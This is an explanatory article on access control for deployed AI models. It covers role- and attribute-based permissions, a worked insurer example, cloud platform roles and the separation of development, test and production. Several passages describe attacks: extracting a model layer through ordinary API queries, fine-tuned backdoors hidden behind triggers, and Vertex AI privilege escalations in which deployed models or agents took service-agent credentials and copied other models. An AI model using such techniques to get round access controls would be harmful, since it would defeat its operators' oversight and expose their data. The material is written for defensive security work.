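# Access control for deployed AI models: who may call, fine-tune, change or copy a model, and how access is justified

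## AI models as things to protect, and the basics of access control

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which resources. For an organisation that runs an AI model, the resources are the model and its associated files and settings. The actions include sending the model requests, training it further, replacing the version that customers use and copying it to another machine. The organisation has to decide who may do each of these, on which machines and for what reason, and be able to show later that its decisions were followed.

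Most of the ideas in access control for AI models come from ordinary computing and are decades older than today's models. The old rules apply almost unchanged, but some of the assumptions behind them don't hold for models. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, treats models as software, open to the same vulnerabilities as any other. By contrast, when ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, announced its security baseline for AI, it stressed that these systems pose a challenge that traditional software did not.

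### The parts of a deployed model

The central asset to protect is the model's weights, the learned numbers, often billions of them, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the owner's safeguards. NSA considers the weights a particularly critical component because they embody the computing power, training data and engineering that went into the model. According to RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, stealing or altering them can lead to a replica of the model, worse performance or targeted attacks.

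Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, which changes how the model behaves. Some methods change the model's own weights. Others produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the serving system loads alongside the base model. Anyone who can swap the adapter can therefore change the model's behaviour without touching the base weights.

Two more parts, the system prompt and the safety filters, are outside the weights. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the operator places before every user's request. Safety filters are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. Changing either can take a minute in a text editor, whereas fine-tuning takes data and computing time.

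Production systems load approved versions of the model from a store called the model registry, so anyone who can write to the registry can decide which model customers get. Customers normally have access only to the API, an interface that lets people and programs send requests to a hosted model without holding its weights.

Google's *Controls*, a list of measures from the company's Secure AI Framework, includes keeping an inventory of all models, data and code, because an organisation can't protect what it has lost track of. It also includes minimising internal access to them. Official standards are still being developed. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and the components it covers include weights and configuration settings. NIST recently renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems".

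### How a model differs from ordinary software

An administrator can end an employee's use of a hosted model within minutes by cancelling their account, but this does not affect any weight file the employee has already copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when developers publish a model's weights on purpose, nobody can recall them, anyone can modify the model and run it on their own computer, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model. Fewer people have a stolen copy at first, but the owner has no more control over it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools that trace harmful models in circulation, since prevention cannot be the only defence once weights are public.

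Stolen source code is also hard to get back, so this difference is partly one of degree. A stolen weight file is worse because it contains so much of the product. The filters, the logs and the power to ban an account stay on the owner's servers, so they don't constrain whoever holds the copy.

Changes to a model are also hard to inspect. A programmer's changes to ordinary software can be read by a colleague before they go live, but fine-tuning changes a great many numbers, and no reviewer can read those as they would read code. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call such differences "not generally interpretable". They note that the training examples would give some clue but are often unavailable or too numerous to work through.

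A small change to a model can have a large effect. *TFL* (2026), a paper on tampering with weights in computer memory, cites earlier work in which altering a single bit severely compromised Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights. Changes can also be hard to detect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) deals with backdoors, behaviours that a fine-tune plants in a model and that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing may well miss the backdoor.

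Researchers have made some progress on reading these changes, which is called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picked out tokens related to a hidden training objective even on unrelated text, and in some cases where earlier methods had failed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* puts several techniques into a common form. Each takes the difference between a suspect model and a reference, extracts a few main directions from it at each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of tokens. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language, and it worked in two proof-of-concept settings.

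A ranked list of suspicious words gives an investigator a good lead but much less information than a line-by-line review would. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, is even less informative, because it shows that the weights have changed but not what the change does. An organisation that cannot judge a change by reading it has to rely more on controlling who may make it.

Normal use can also leak parts of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used typical API access to recover one complete layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The layer, which they recovered in a mathematically equivalent form, converts the model's internal state into scores for the possible next tokens. They also learned the width of that internal state, 1,024 numbers in one model and 2,048 in the other, and estimated that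 recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000 in queries. These models are old now, and a single layer is far from a working copy, but the attackers needed only the access a paying customer had. Permission to call a model therefore also lets someone learn something about it. NSA advises that APIs return only the minimal data a task requires.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

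*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting that party access to something. These definitions are still useful. Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. A thief with a stolen API key passes authentication because the key is genuine, and can then do everything the key's owner is allowed to do. An employee who logs in under her own name may still hold permissions that nobody should have given her.

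*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) includes autonomous services and applications, as well as people, among possible requesters. It states that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it. An account belonging to a program, a pipeline or an AI agent is called a service identity, and it needs limits as much as a human account does.

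Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, each program and user should have only the access required for its task. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine if someone later suspects misuse of a privilege. They also recommended denying access by default, because people quickly notice when access is wrongly refused but may not notice, in normal use, when it is wrongly granted.

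A customer-support program that sends questions to one approved model version does not need permission to list the registry, start a fine-tuning job or read the weights. If the program lacks those permissions, an attacker who takes it over can run up a bill and probe the model, but cannot retrain the model or copy its weights. For AI agents, Google wants least privilege to depend on the task, so that an agent's permissions adapt to each user's request.

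A grant is a recorded permission that specifies who may take which action on which model, in which environment, and until when. Its business justification is a written reason, tied to a task. Someone approves the grant for that reason, and a reviewer later checks the grant against it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a precedent for this, the "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

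### Role-based access control

The simplest way to store access grants is to keep a list, for each resource, of everyone who may use it. These lists become outdated unless someone remembers to remove names when circumstances change, and Hu and colleagues observe that users accumulate privileges when nobody does. Role-based access control (RBAC) instead attaches permissions to roles, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold.

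In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed basing access on a user's role, as an alternative to the two kinds of control in the US defence criteria of the time. Mandatory control compares a document's security label with the reader's clearance, which suits little besides classified files. Discretionary control lets users pass on access to whatever they control. Companies mostly used discretionary control, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought was a mistake because employees seldom own the information they work with. In their example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that power to a nurse. By the same logic, an engineer who trains a model for a company has no right to give a colleague a copy.

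Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, turned the idea into a family of formal models. The simplest starts from a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P, and connects them with two relations:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the pairs that record which users hold which roles
- PA ⊆ P × R, the pairs that record which permissions each role carries

A user works in a session s and activates some of the roles that UA allows. If roles(s) is the set of active roles, the session has the permissions

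⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r in roles(s).

The system therefore allows a request for permission p exactly when at least one active role carries p.

Suppose Ana holds two roles. As a tuner she may start fine-tuning jobs, and as a releaser she may promote model versions, which means moving them from one environment to the next, ending in production. If she activates only the tuner role, any attempt to promote a version fails, whether it comes from her or from a faulty script running in her session. Sandhu and colleagues see this as supporting least privilege, since a user can leave a powerful role inactive until she needs it. It protects more against accidents than against deliberate misuse, because Ana can activate the releaser role herself.

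Assigning permissions through roles saves much of the work of assigning them directly. With 200 employees and 30 permissions, direct assignment means keeping up to 6,000 user-permission pairs correct. With five roles and one role per person, there are 200 entries in UA and at most 150 in PA. A job's duties also change less often than the person doing it. Roles are easier to review, too. Sandhu and colleagues hold that finding out what a role permits should be about as easy as finding out who holds it. Unix user groups often fail that test, because listing a group's permissions can mean searching every file. RBAC became an American national standard in 2004, according to NIST.

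A security officer can still configure RBAC in a way that violates least privilege, as Sandhu and colleagues concede. RBAC is also awkward for enforcing some rules, including certain forms of separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. A common way to do this is two-person approval, where access is given only after a second authorised person agrees. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguished a static form of separation, in which nobody may hold two conflicting roles, from a dynamic form, in which a person may hold both but may not use them on the same item. A static rule would require Ana to give up one of her roles, while a dynamic rule would let her keep both and stop her only from promoting a version that she trained. Enforcing the dynamic rule requires a record of who trained each version, which roles do not provide.

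### Attribute-based access control

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can use such facts directly. In the definition of Hu and colleagues, the system grants or denies each request on the basis of attributes, which are simply named values such as "team = translation". The whole scheme amounts to one function:

decision(subject, object, action, request conditions) → permit or deny

The subject is the requester and the object is the resource. Request conditions include device, network, location and time. When a request arrives, the mechanism gathers the current attributes, evaluates the rules against them and enforces the result. Ana's case needs only one clause, which denies promotion if the subject trained the object.

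Here is a rule that RBAC alone expresses badly. An engineer may fine-tune a model only if the model belongs to her own team, she has completed data-handling training within the past year, and she is using a device that the company manages. As an ABAC policy:

permit if action = fine-tune, and team(subject) = team(object), and days since training(subject) ≤ 365, and device(request) = managed

With roles alone, a company with twelve teams needs twelve tuner roles. Somebody has to remove the role from each engineer on the day her training lapses, and the roles don't take her device into account. Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which staff may open medical records only from certain places and after recent privacy training. They use the common term "role explosion" for the result of forcing such rules into RBAC.

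Role-based access control (RBAC) is roughly a special case of attribute-based access control (ABAC) in which the rules depend only on the subject's role, since a role is itself an attribute. An organisation can use roles to decide broadly who gets access, then use other attributes to narrow that access. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 rules allow this, since they make an authorised role necessary for an action but not sufficient.

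NSA recommends RBAC for AI models, "or preferably" ABAC where feasible, but that preference deserves some caution. Hu and colleagues warn that ABAC can become complex across a large enterprise, and they expressly decline to compare its cost and effectiveness with the alternatives. ABAC also depends on accurate data. If the staff directory lists an engineer under the wrong team, a rule based on team gives her access to the wrong models. UA and PA together give a ready list of who can do what under RBAC, but ABAC has no fixed list because access depends on attributes and conditions that may change by the hour.

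### Two meanings of "environment"

"Environment-based" access can mean two things. In software engineering, an environment is a separate set of machines, accounts and data for one stage of work: development, test (also called staging) or production. Hu and colleagues use "environment conditions" to mean the circumstances of a request, such as the time, the user's location or the current threat level. "Request conditions" is a clearer name for these.

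A single policy can use both the stage of work and the conditions of the request. For example, it may allow an engineer at her desk on a managed laptop to fine-tune a model in development, but deny the same job in production because the stage of work is different. It may also deny the development job if she tries it at midnight from a hotel network, because the request conditions are different.

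## Deciding which roles may do what to a model

An organisation can turn these ideas into a policy by listing its models, the actions someone could take on them, and the people and programs that might take those actions, then filling in a table with a decision for every combination. FINOS's *Role-Based Access Control for AI Data*, guidance for financial institutions, treats such a table as the blueprint for configuring the technical controls.

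The list of models should include every fine-tuned version, adapter and backup, because each is a separate file that someone could change or take. For each of them, the organisation decides who may do seven things:

- call the model, which means sending it requests and receiving answers
- fine-tune it
- edit its system prompt or safety settings
- promote a version to the next environment
- copy the weights, including any adapter, to somewhere else
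- read the logs, which hold past requests and answers and a record of who changed what
- grant access to other people or programs

Cloud platforms split these actions into finer permissions. On Google's Vertex AI, the administrator role has more than 300, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* (IAM stands for identity and access management). Few managers could check a table of that size, so it is easier to decide the policy for the seven actions first and then translate it into platform permissions.

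Roles should follow the work people do with the models, which may not match their job titles. FINOS's examples are data scientist, machine-learning engineer, data steward, system administrator, business user and auditor. FINOS recommends documenting the access that pipelines, service accounts and the models themselves need in the same way.

### A worked example

An example insurer has 60 staff who work with three models. The claims model summarises claim files for claims handlers, the customer assistant answers questions on the company's website, and the fraud model scores claims for signs of fraud. The insurer holds the weights of all three and runs them in four environments: development (D), test (T), production (P) and recovery (R), a standby copy that takes over when production fails.

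In the table below, each letter marks an environment where the role may take the action. For promoting and copying, the letter marks the destination. A dash means no access, and an asterisk means a second person must approve.

| Role (staff) | Call | Fine-tune | Edit prompt or safety settings | Promote | Copy weights | Read logs | Grant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller (44) | P, R | – | – | – | – | – | – |
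| Tuner (6) | D, T | D | D | T | – | D, T | – |
| Releaser (3) | T | – | – | P | – | T | – |
| Operator (3) | – | – | – | – | R* | – | – |
| Access administrator (2) | – | – | – | – | – | – | D, T, P, R* |
| Auditor (2) | – | – | – | – | – | D, T, P, R | – |

Thirty of the 42 cells are dashes, because the insurer denies access by default. Each person holds a role only for named models. Of the 44 callers, 38 handle ordinary claims and may call the claims model. The other six investigate fraud and may call both the claims model and the fraud model. No employee calls the customer assistant in production, because the website calls it under its own account.

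Tuners will probably object to the table more than any other role. They may promote a version into test on their own, since no customer or claims handler depends on that environment, but they need a releaser to move it into production. They also can't read production logs, because these contain claimants' injuries and home addresses, even though the logs are the best record of where the model fails. As a compromise, an auditor extracts the entries about a reported fault and removes the names, which is slower than letting the tuner read the logs.

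Tuners are not allowed to copy weights, but this restricts them less than they may expect. A training job has to read the base weights, but it runs on the insurer's machines under the job's own account, and the engineer who starts it never handles the file. However, she cannot debug on her laptop.

It is harder to decide which role should edit the system prompt and safety settings. A tuner usually has to adjust the prompt and the training together, so the insurer allows both in development. This means one person can loosen a filter and train the model to produce what the filter used to block. The insurer relies on the releaser to catch this, since both changes need her approval before they reach production. A larger company might create a seventh role for safety settings. Nobody may edit safety settings directly in production, so the insurer also needs a fast procedure for changing them if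 the customer assistant starts giving dangerous advice.

Releasers may call models in test because they have to try out a fine-tune to judge it. Operators keep the machines running. They may copy weights into recovery, since a standby is useless without them, but two operators have to agree because no other employee may copy a weight file. Operators have no need to call the models or see the logs. The table records only what the insurer permits, so an operator with full control of a machine could probably get round these limits.

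Access administrators can't do anything to a model themselves, but they could grant anyone any permission. Each grant therefore needs a second person's approval, and administrators may not grant access to themselves. Auditors may read every log but may not change anything. An auditor who wants to reproduce a problem that a customer reported has to ask someone else to call the model, which is inconvenient but keeps auditors' own activity out of the logs they review.

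### Powers to keep apart

Some powers are reasonable alone and dangerous together. Shukla (2025), in *Access Governance Blueprint for AI Landing Zone*, a Microsoft design for Azure customers, separates the responsibilities for building, deploying, operating and securing a system. The insurer forbids four combinations in one person:

- Fine-tuning and approving promotion to production. She could train a hidden behaviour into the claims model and release it to 38 claims handlers without anyone else examining it.
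- Editing safety settings and approving promotion to production. She could switch off a filter for every customer.
- Granting access and any of the other six actions. An administrator who was also an operator could make a second account an operator and use it to approve her own copy of the weights.
- Auditing and any action that the logs record. She would be checking her own work.

Ana, the engineer who held both the tuner and releaser roles, would have to give up one of them under this strict rule. The insurer can apply it because it has six tuners and three releasers. A company with only two engineers would probably need the dynamic form of separation instead.

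### Role explosion

The table has six roles, but each person's access also depends on the environment and the model. With roles alone, the insurer would need a separate role for each combination, such as "tuner, development, claims model". That makes 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 roles for 60 people. Only 15 of the 24 pairings of role and environment carry any permission (callers, for example, have no access to development), so the insurer could cut the total to 15 × 3 = 45. A fourth model would add 15 more.

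Six roles and two attributes, environment and model, express the same policy:

permit if environment(object) ∈ table(role, action), and model(object) ∈ models(subject, role)

Here table(role, action) is the set of letters in the cell for that role and action, and environment(object) is the destination when someone promotes or copies a model. models(subject, role) is the list of models for which the person holds that role. Each person has to have a separate list for each role. Otherwise an engineer who tunes the claims model and only calls the fraud model could tune both. When the insurer adds a fourth model, it updates the lists of the people who will work on it and creates no new roles.

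In return, the insurer gives up the ready list of who has access that roles provide. With 72 roles, an auditor can see who may fine-tune the claims model in development by opening one membership list, whereas with attributes the rule has to be run for every person. Covering all staff, actions, models and environments takes 60 × 7 × 3 × 4 = 5,040 decisions. A computer can make these in moments, and the results stay valid until somebody changes a role or a list. If the rule also uses request conditions, the auditor can find out only who could get access under some circumstances.

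People can also gain access by changing a model's attributes. Anyone who can relabel a production model as a development model can make it available to the tuners assigned to it, so only those who can grant access should be able to change labels. This applies to Amazon Bedrock, which supports attribute-based rules through resource tags, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock works with IAM*.

### How the main cloud platforms divide the actions

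An insurer that rents its models from a cloud company has to translate this table into the platform's permissions. The three largest platforms all allow narrow permissions, but their ready-made roles often combine powers that the insurer wants to separate.

Each API operation on Amazon Bedrock corresponds to an action that a customer's policy can allow or deny, according to *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A customer can therefore let a role call models and do nothing else. The ready-made policy AmazonBedrockFullAccess is far broader, and AWS describes it as granting administrative permission to create, read, update and delete Bedrock resources. *IAM role does not have AmazonBedrockFullAccess managed policy attached*, a check in the cloud-security tool Prowler, rates attaching this policy to an ordinary role as a high-severity problem.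 An attacker who took over such a role could call any model and change the safety filters and the logging.

AWS created a narrower policy, AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess, in June 2025, and it had reached its eighth version by April 2026. Vendors can change their policies after a customer has approved them. AWS may add permissions to these policies but does not remove them, because removing them could break customers' existing access. The insurer can avoid unexpected changes by writing its own policy.

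An example policy from AWS allows every Bedrock action and then denies calls to all but a few approved models. The policy controls which models people can call, but it leaves the other Bedrock actions open if used alone. AWS also describes limits that a large customer can apply to its whole organisation.

Microsoft offers several built-in roles for its Azure OpenAI service:

| Power | OpenAI User | OpenAI Contributor | Cognitive Services Contributor |
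|---|---|---|---|
| Call the API with one's own sign-in | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tune | no | yes | yes |
| Create or edit deployments | no | yes | yes |
| Read stored requests and answers | no | yes | yes |
| Create content filters | no | no | yes |
| Copy API keys | no | no | yes |

The User role suits the insurer's callers. But if the insurer gave its tuners the OpenAI Contributor role so that they could fine-tune, they could also deploy the result and read stored conversations. Holders of the even broader Cognitive Services Contributor role can't call the API with their own sign-in, but they can copy the API keys. Microsoft warns in its documentation for Foundry, its current AI platform, that a key gives full access without role restrictions. A narrow Azure OpenAI role also doesn't restrict someone who is an Owner or Contributor of the whole Azure subscription, because she keeps the powers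 of that broader role.

Foundry's built-in roles only partly separate building from managing. A Foundry User can build in a project but not deploy models, while a Foundry Account Owner can deploy models but can't build without first assigning herself the Foundry User role. Fine-tuning requires both kinds of permission, and Foundry Owner is the only built-in role that has both, but it can also assign some roles to other people. Microsoft suggests the alternative of giving someone both the User and Account Owner roles, but that person could also assign roles. To separate fine-tuning, release and role assignment, the insurer would probably need custom roles, which Microsoft supports.

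Microsoft suggests that companies with no need to separate duties make everyone a Foundry Owner. At the insurer, this would let 44 claims staff deploy models.

Google made Vertex AI part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Calling a model there requires one permission. Google Cloud's *Access control* lists many more for tuning, including permission to deploy models to endpoints, the addresses where they receive requests. A company that copies this list into a custom role therefore gives its tuners some of the releaser's power. The Vertex AI administrator role covers at least five of the insurer's seven actions, since its holder can call, tune, deploy and export models and decide who may use an endpoint.

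Google recommends custom roles because the ready-made ones often grant more permissions than a user needs. In its example, a program given only permission to call one endpoint can use that endpoint but not control it. OpenAI also lets customers create custom roles, for the organisation or for one project. The same permissions apply to the API and the web dashboard, so a person who isn't allowed to do something in one can't do it through the other.

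### Broad default permissions on Vertex AI

Even a carefully written role can give more access than it appears to. On Vertex AI, much of the work runs under service agents, which are accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can reach a customer's resources. A user with few permissions may be able to run code under a service agent that has many permissions.

*ModeLeak*, research by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two such problems (The Hacker News, November 2024). The permission to create custom jobs, which let users run their own code while tuning a model, was too powerful. The code ran under a service agent that by default could read, change and delete all the storage in the customer's project and read all its database tables. A user with only the custom job permission could therefore reach all of that data. That permission is still on Google's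 list of permissions for tuning.

The other problem concerned deployment. In a test project, the researchers deployed a model that contained malicious code. The code ran under an account with only read access, but that was enough to copy every other model deployed in the project. They also obtained the adapters of fine-tuned language models, even though Google's console disabled the export button for those models. An employee who unknowingly deployed a poisoned model from a public site could have exposed the company's other models in the same way. Google fixed both problems. Unit 42 recommended letting very few people deploy models to projects that contain sensitive or production models.

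In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson's *Double Agent* described similar problems in Vertex AI. On clusters running Ray, a tool that spreads computing work over many machines, a user with the read-only Viewer role could open a session with full control of the cluster's main machine and take over the service agent attached to it. That service agent could read and write storage, logs and databases, although limits on its credentials stopped it from managing other accounts. Shparaga and Hasson also found that permission to update an AI agent on Vertex AI let a user take over a different service agent and read chat sessions and stored files. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and did not promise a fix.

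Further research on Vertex AI by Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 became public at the end of March. *Double Agents* describes a demonstration in a controlled environment, although the OECD's incident monitor lists it as *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). The researchers deployed their own AI agent and used it to obtain the credentials of its default service agent. With these credentials, they could read all the storage in the customer's project and download restricted software images belonging to Google. Google confirmed that other controls prevented the service agent from altering Google's production images. The credentials also carried broad default settings for services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but those gave no access without further permissions, which Google does not grant by default.

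In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and changed how its development kit deploys agents. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Google's description of the default role now warns that permission to create an agent implies read access to the project's stored files, but customers still have to narrow that access themselves.

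These cases share a cause. A person who can run code under a service identity has that identity's permissions as well as her own. If P(x) is the set of permissions granted to x, the effective permissions of a role r are

E(r) = P(r) ∪ ⋃ { P(s) : r can run code as s }

If one service identity can run code as another, the other identity's permissions count too, so a table that lists only P(r) understates access. At the insurer, tuners run their code under the tuning pipeline's account. If that account could read the weights of production models, tuners could copy those weights despite the dash for copying weights in their column.

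Narrower permissions would not have prevented every weakness on the platform. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 traced another to a storage location with a predictable default name and no ownership check. An outsider who created the location first could receive a customer's uploaded model and replace it with a malicious one.

### Service identities

Programs therefore need their own rows in the table. In its January draft for AI systems, NIST (2026) applies least privilege (control AC-6 in its general catalogue) to users, services, models and pipelines, and explicitly includes AI agents. Organisations are to identify and authorise the minimum access each one needs. The draft suggests separate, unshared identities for training pipelines, the services that run models, and monitoring agents. It would restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

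The insurer has five programs that need access:

| Program | What it may do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Call the customer assistant | P, R |
| Tuning pipeline | Read base weights and approved training data, save new versions | D |
| Test promotion pipeline | Move a version that a tuner has submitted | D to T |
| Production promotion pipeline | Move a version that a releaser has approved | T to P |
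| Monitoring program | Read logs and send alerts | P, R |

If one promotion pipeline did both jobs, it would need write access to production whenever a tuner used it. A tuner who found a way to run code in it could then release her own model. With separate identities, the same fault would affect only the test environment.

Separate identities also make the logs more useful. If the website and the monitoring program shared an account, an auditor could not tell from the logs which of them had called the customer assistant. FINOS adds that organisations should manage these programs' credentials throughout their life, for example by replacing them regularly. Google announced in April 2026 that its platform gives each AI agent a unique cryptographic identity, which leaves a record of every action the agent takes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That record helps auditors, but somebody still has to keep each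 agent's permissions narrow.

NIST also expects that people and programs will need different access at different stages of a model's life. For example, the tuning pipeline needs its training data while a project is running but not afterwards.

### The status of the NIST overlays

The AC-6 text comes from an annotated outline that NIST issued for discussion at a workshop, so it is not yet a standard. The outline is part of a NIST project that will produce a series of documents, called overlays, adapting its general controls to AI. It is written for organisations that already apply NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems, which include least privilege. It adds explanation to AC-6 but does not change the requirement. The wording is often tentative, as in the suggestion that organisations "consider" giving each pipeline its own identity.

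The outline covers only predictive AI, which analyses past data to forecast outcomes or classify cases. The insurer's fraud model is predictive, but the insurer's claims model and customer assistant generate text, and NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI. Two more volumes will cover AI developers and AI agents, whether the agents work alone or in groups.

NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025. It planned to release public drafts of the general overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026) and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS, formerly COSAiS), under an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change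 documents it had already issued. The January outline was still the most recent draft on the project's page when NIST updated the page for the renaming.

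## Separating development, test and production

Under the insurer's table, tuners may fine-tune the claims model in development but not in production. That limit works only if the two environments are separate. If the insurer kept the models for both in one folder, a tuner who could save a new version for development could also overwrite the version that claims handlers use.

### What separation consists of

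P-SSCRM's *Environmental separation*, part of a framework for managing risk in the software supply chain, calls for access controls and divided networks around each environment used to develop software, including the one for model training. In practice, each of the insurer's environments needs its own:

- **Accounts.** People and programs sign in to each environment separately, so an administrator of development has no powers in production.
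- **Keys.** An API key, password or encryption key issued for one environment does not work in another.
- **Network.** Machines in development cannot connect to machines in production.
- **Storage.** Each environment has its own model registry, datasets and system prompts.
- **Logs.** Permission to read one environment's logs does not extend to another's.

*Environment Separation*, a checklist from the security consultancy Secodis, has similar requirements, including separate cloud accounts or clusters and separate sign-in for each environment. These measures depend on one another. For example, dividing the network gives little protection if someone can find a production key in a development log and use it from home.

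Approved models still have to move from test into production. *Back to Basics DevSecOps* (2024), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, recommends separate pipelines for development and production, with neither exposed directly to the internet. If test pushes models into production, the test environment needs a key that can write to production, and an attacker who takes over test gets that key. The insurer's production pipeline instead runs inside production and fetches approved versions from test. An attacker in test could still supply a bad file, but could not install one directly.

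### One version's path to production

Suppose the insurer's tuners are working on version 8 of the claims model. This table shows everything that may cross a boundary along the way:

| Boundary | What may cross | Who or what moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Into development | Base weights and approved claim files, with names removed | The managers responsible for the model and the data |
| Development to test | Version 8 with its system prompt and safety settings | Test promotion pipeline, after a tuner submits the version |
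| Test to production | The same files, unchanged | Production promotion pipeline, after a releaser approves |
| Production to recovery | A copy of the same files | Two operators |
| Production to development | Log entries about a reported fault, with names removed | An auditor |

In development, a tuner starts a fine-tuning job, tries out the result, adjusts the system prompt and repeats this until she is satisfied. When she submits the version to the test environment, the training files and development keys stay in development.

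In test, tuners and releasers may call version 8 but may not change it. If a releaser notices that its summaries leave out accident dates, the model goes back to development and returns as version 9. Editing the prompt in test would be quicker, but the earlier test results would then come from a different combination of prompt and weights than the one that reaches customers.

The same applies to compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable requirements from a software security community, calls for repeating the safety tests on the compressed version. The insurer should therefore compress the model before it enters the test environment.

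Production also needs to check that the files it receives are the ones the releaser approved. Under AISVS, an authorised party signs every part of the model, including adapters and safety models. Production checks the signatures when it deploys and loads the model, and rejects any file that is unsigned or has changed since signing. AWS's *Digital attestation verification for zero trust deployments* goes further and recommends a signed record of every action during development. The production pipeline could then refuse a version that lacks a record of its safety tests, even if its files are intact.

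Once version 8 is in production, claims handlers can call it but tuners no longer can.

### Why AI work strains the separation

Ordinary software teams can usually build and test with made-up data, so most sensitive information stays in production. AI teams often have sensitive data in the development environment instead, because a model has to learn from real data, as OWASP's *Development-time threats* explains. OWASP therefore considers that ISO 27002's control 8.31, the usual international control on separating environments, covers AI only partly.

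Realistic tests need real data. Invented claim files are fine for checking that the software runs, but they tend to lack the misspellings, contradictory dates and badly scanned forms that cause a model to fail. Real files with the names removed keep those features, but a rare injury in a small town may still identify someone.

In some systems, development and production overlap by design. If a model keeps learning from data it collects in use, some of its training data is in production. A model may also look up documents while answering, as a customer assistant might look up policy terms. OWASP recommends protecting those documents like training data, because they also affect what the model does.

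Evaluation requires the full model, because a smaller one may pass a safety test that the full one fails. A website, by contrast, can be tested against a small copy of its database. The test environment must therefore hold the complete weights, and the development environment usually must too, because fine-tuning starts from them. A thief who copies the weights from test gets the same model as one who copies them from production.

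Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that in a given year the chance of a theft is 1% in production and 5% each in development and test, and that the three risks are independent. The chance of losing the weights somewhere is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 10.7%

Making production ten times safer lowers this only to 9.8%. Bringing development and test up to production's original standard lowers it to 3.0%.

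The insurer should therefore set the level of protection by what an environment contains, rather than by its name. If each asset a has a sensitivity rating, the rule for an environment e is

protection(e) ≥ max { sensitivity(a) : a is stored in e }

Under this rule, a development environment that holds the same weights as production needs equally strong protection. RAND likewise lists access control and environment hardening as necessary in all four phases of a model's life, from design to operation.

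Engineers would struggle to work if the insurer locked down all of development this tightly. OWASP suggests dividing development into areas and limiting those that hold training data or model parameters to people who work directly with them. The insurer could keep real claim files and weights in a restricted training area and let engineers write and test ordinary code elsewhere with invented files. OWASP also recommends confidential computing where available. This uses features of the computing platform to hide the data and weights from engineers even while a job is using them.

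### What the standards require

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning. Technical controls must enforce the separation and least privilege. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. Its definition of a developer includes any business that adapts a model, so it covers the insurer even if another company trained the base models.

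ETSI also allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments, so the insurer cannot copy its training files into the test environment. It should test on other claim files anyway, because a model may do unusually well on files it was trained on. Those files are just as private, and ETSI requires test data to be protected against unauthorised access too.

The UK government commissioned a guide to its voluntary code of practice, which became the basis for ETSI's work. In the guide, Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, gives examples of how different organisations could separate their environments:

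- A company whose chatbot uses another firm's model has no weights to separate. It uses a different API endpoint for each environment, restricts access to the system prompts and tests with synthetic documents.
- A company with a fraud-detection model develops it with anonymised or synthetic transactions, tracks versions in a registry and promotes them through pipelines that require approval.
- A small organisation developing an openly available model separates its environments with containers, a lightweight way of isolating programs on shared machines, and deploys approved versions with scripts.

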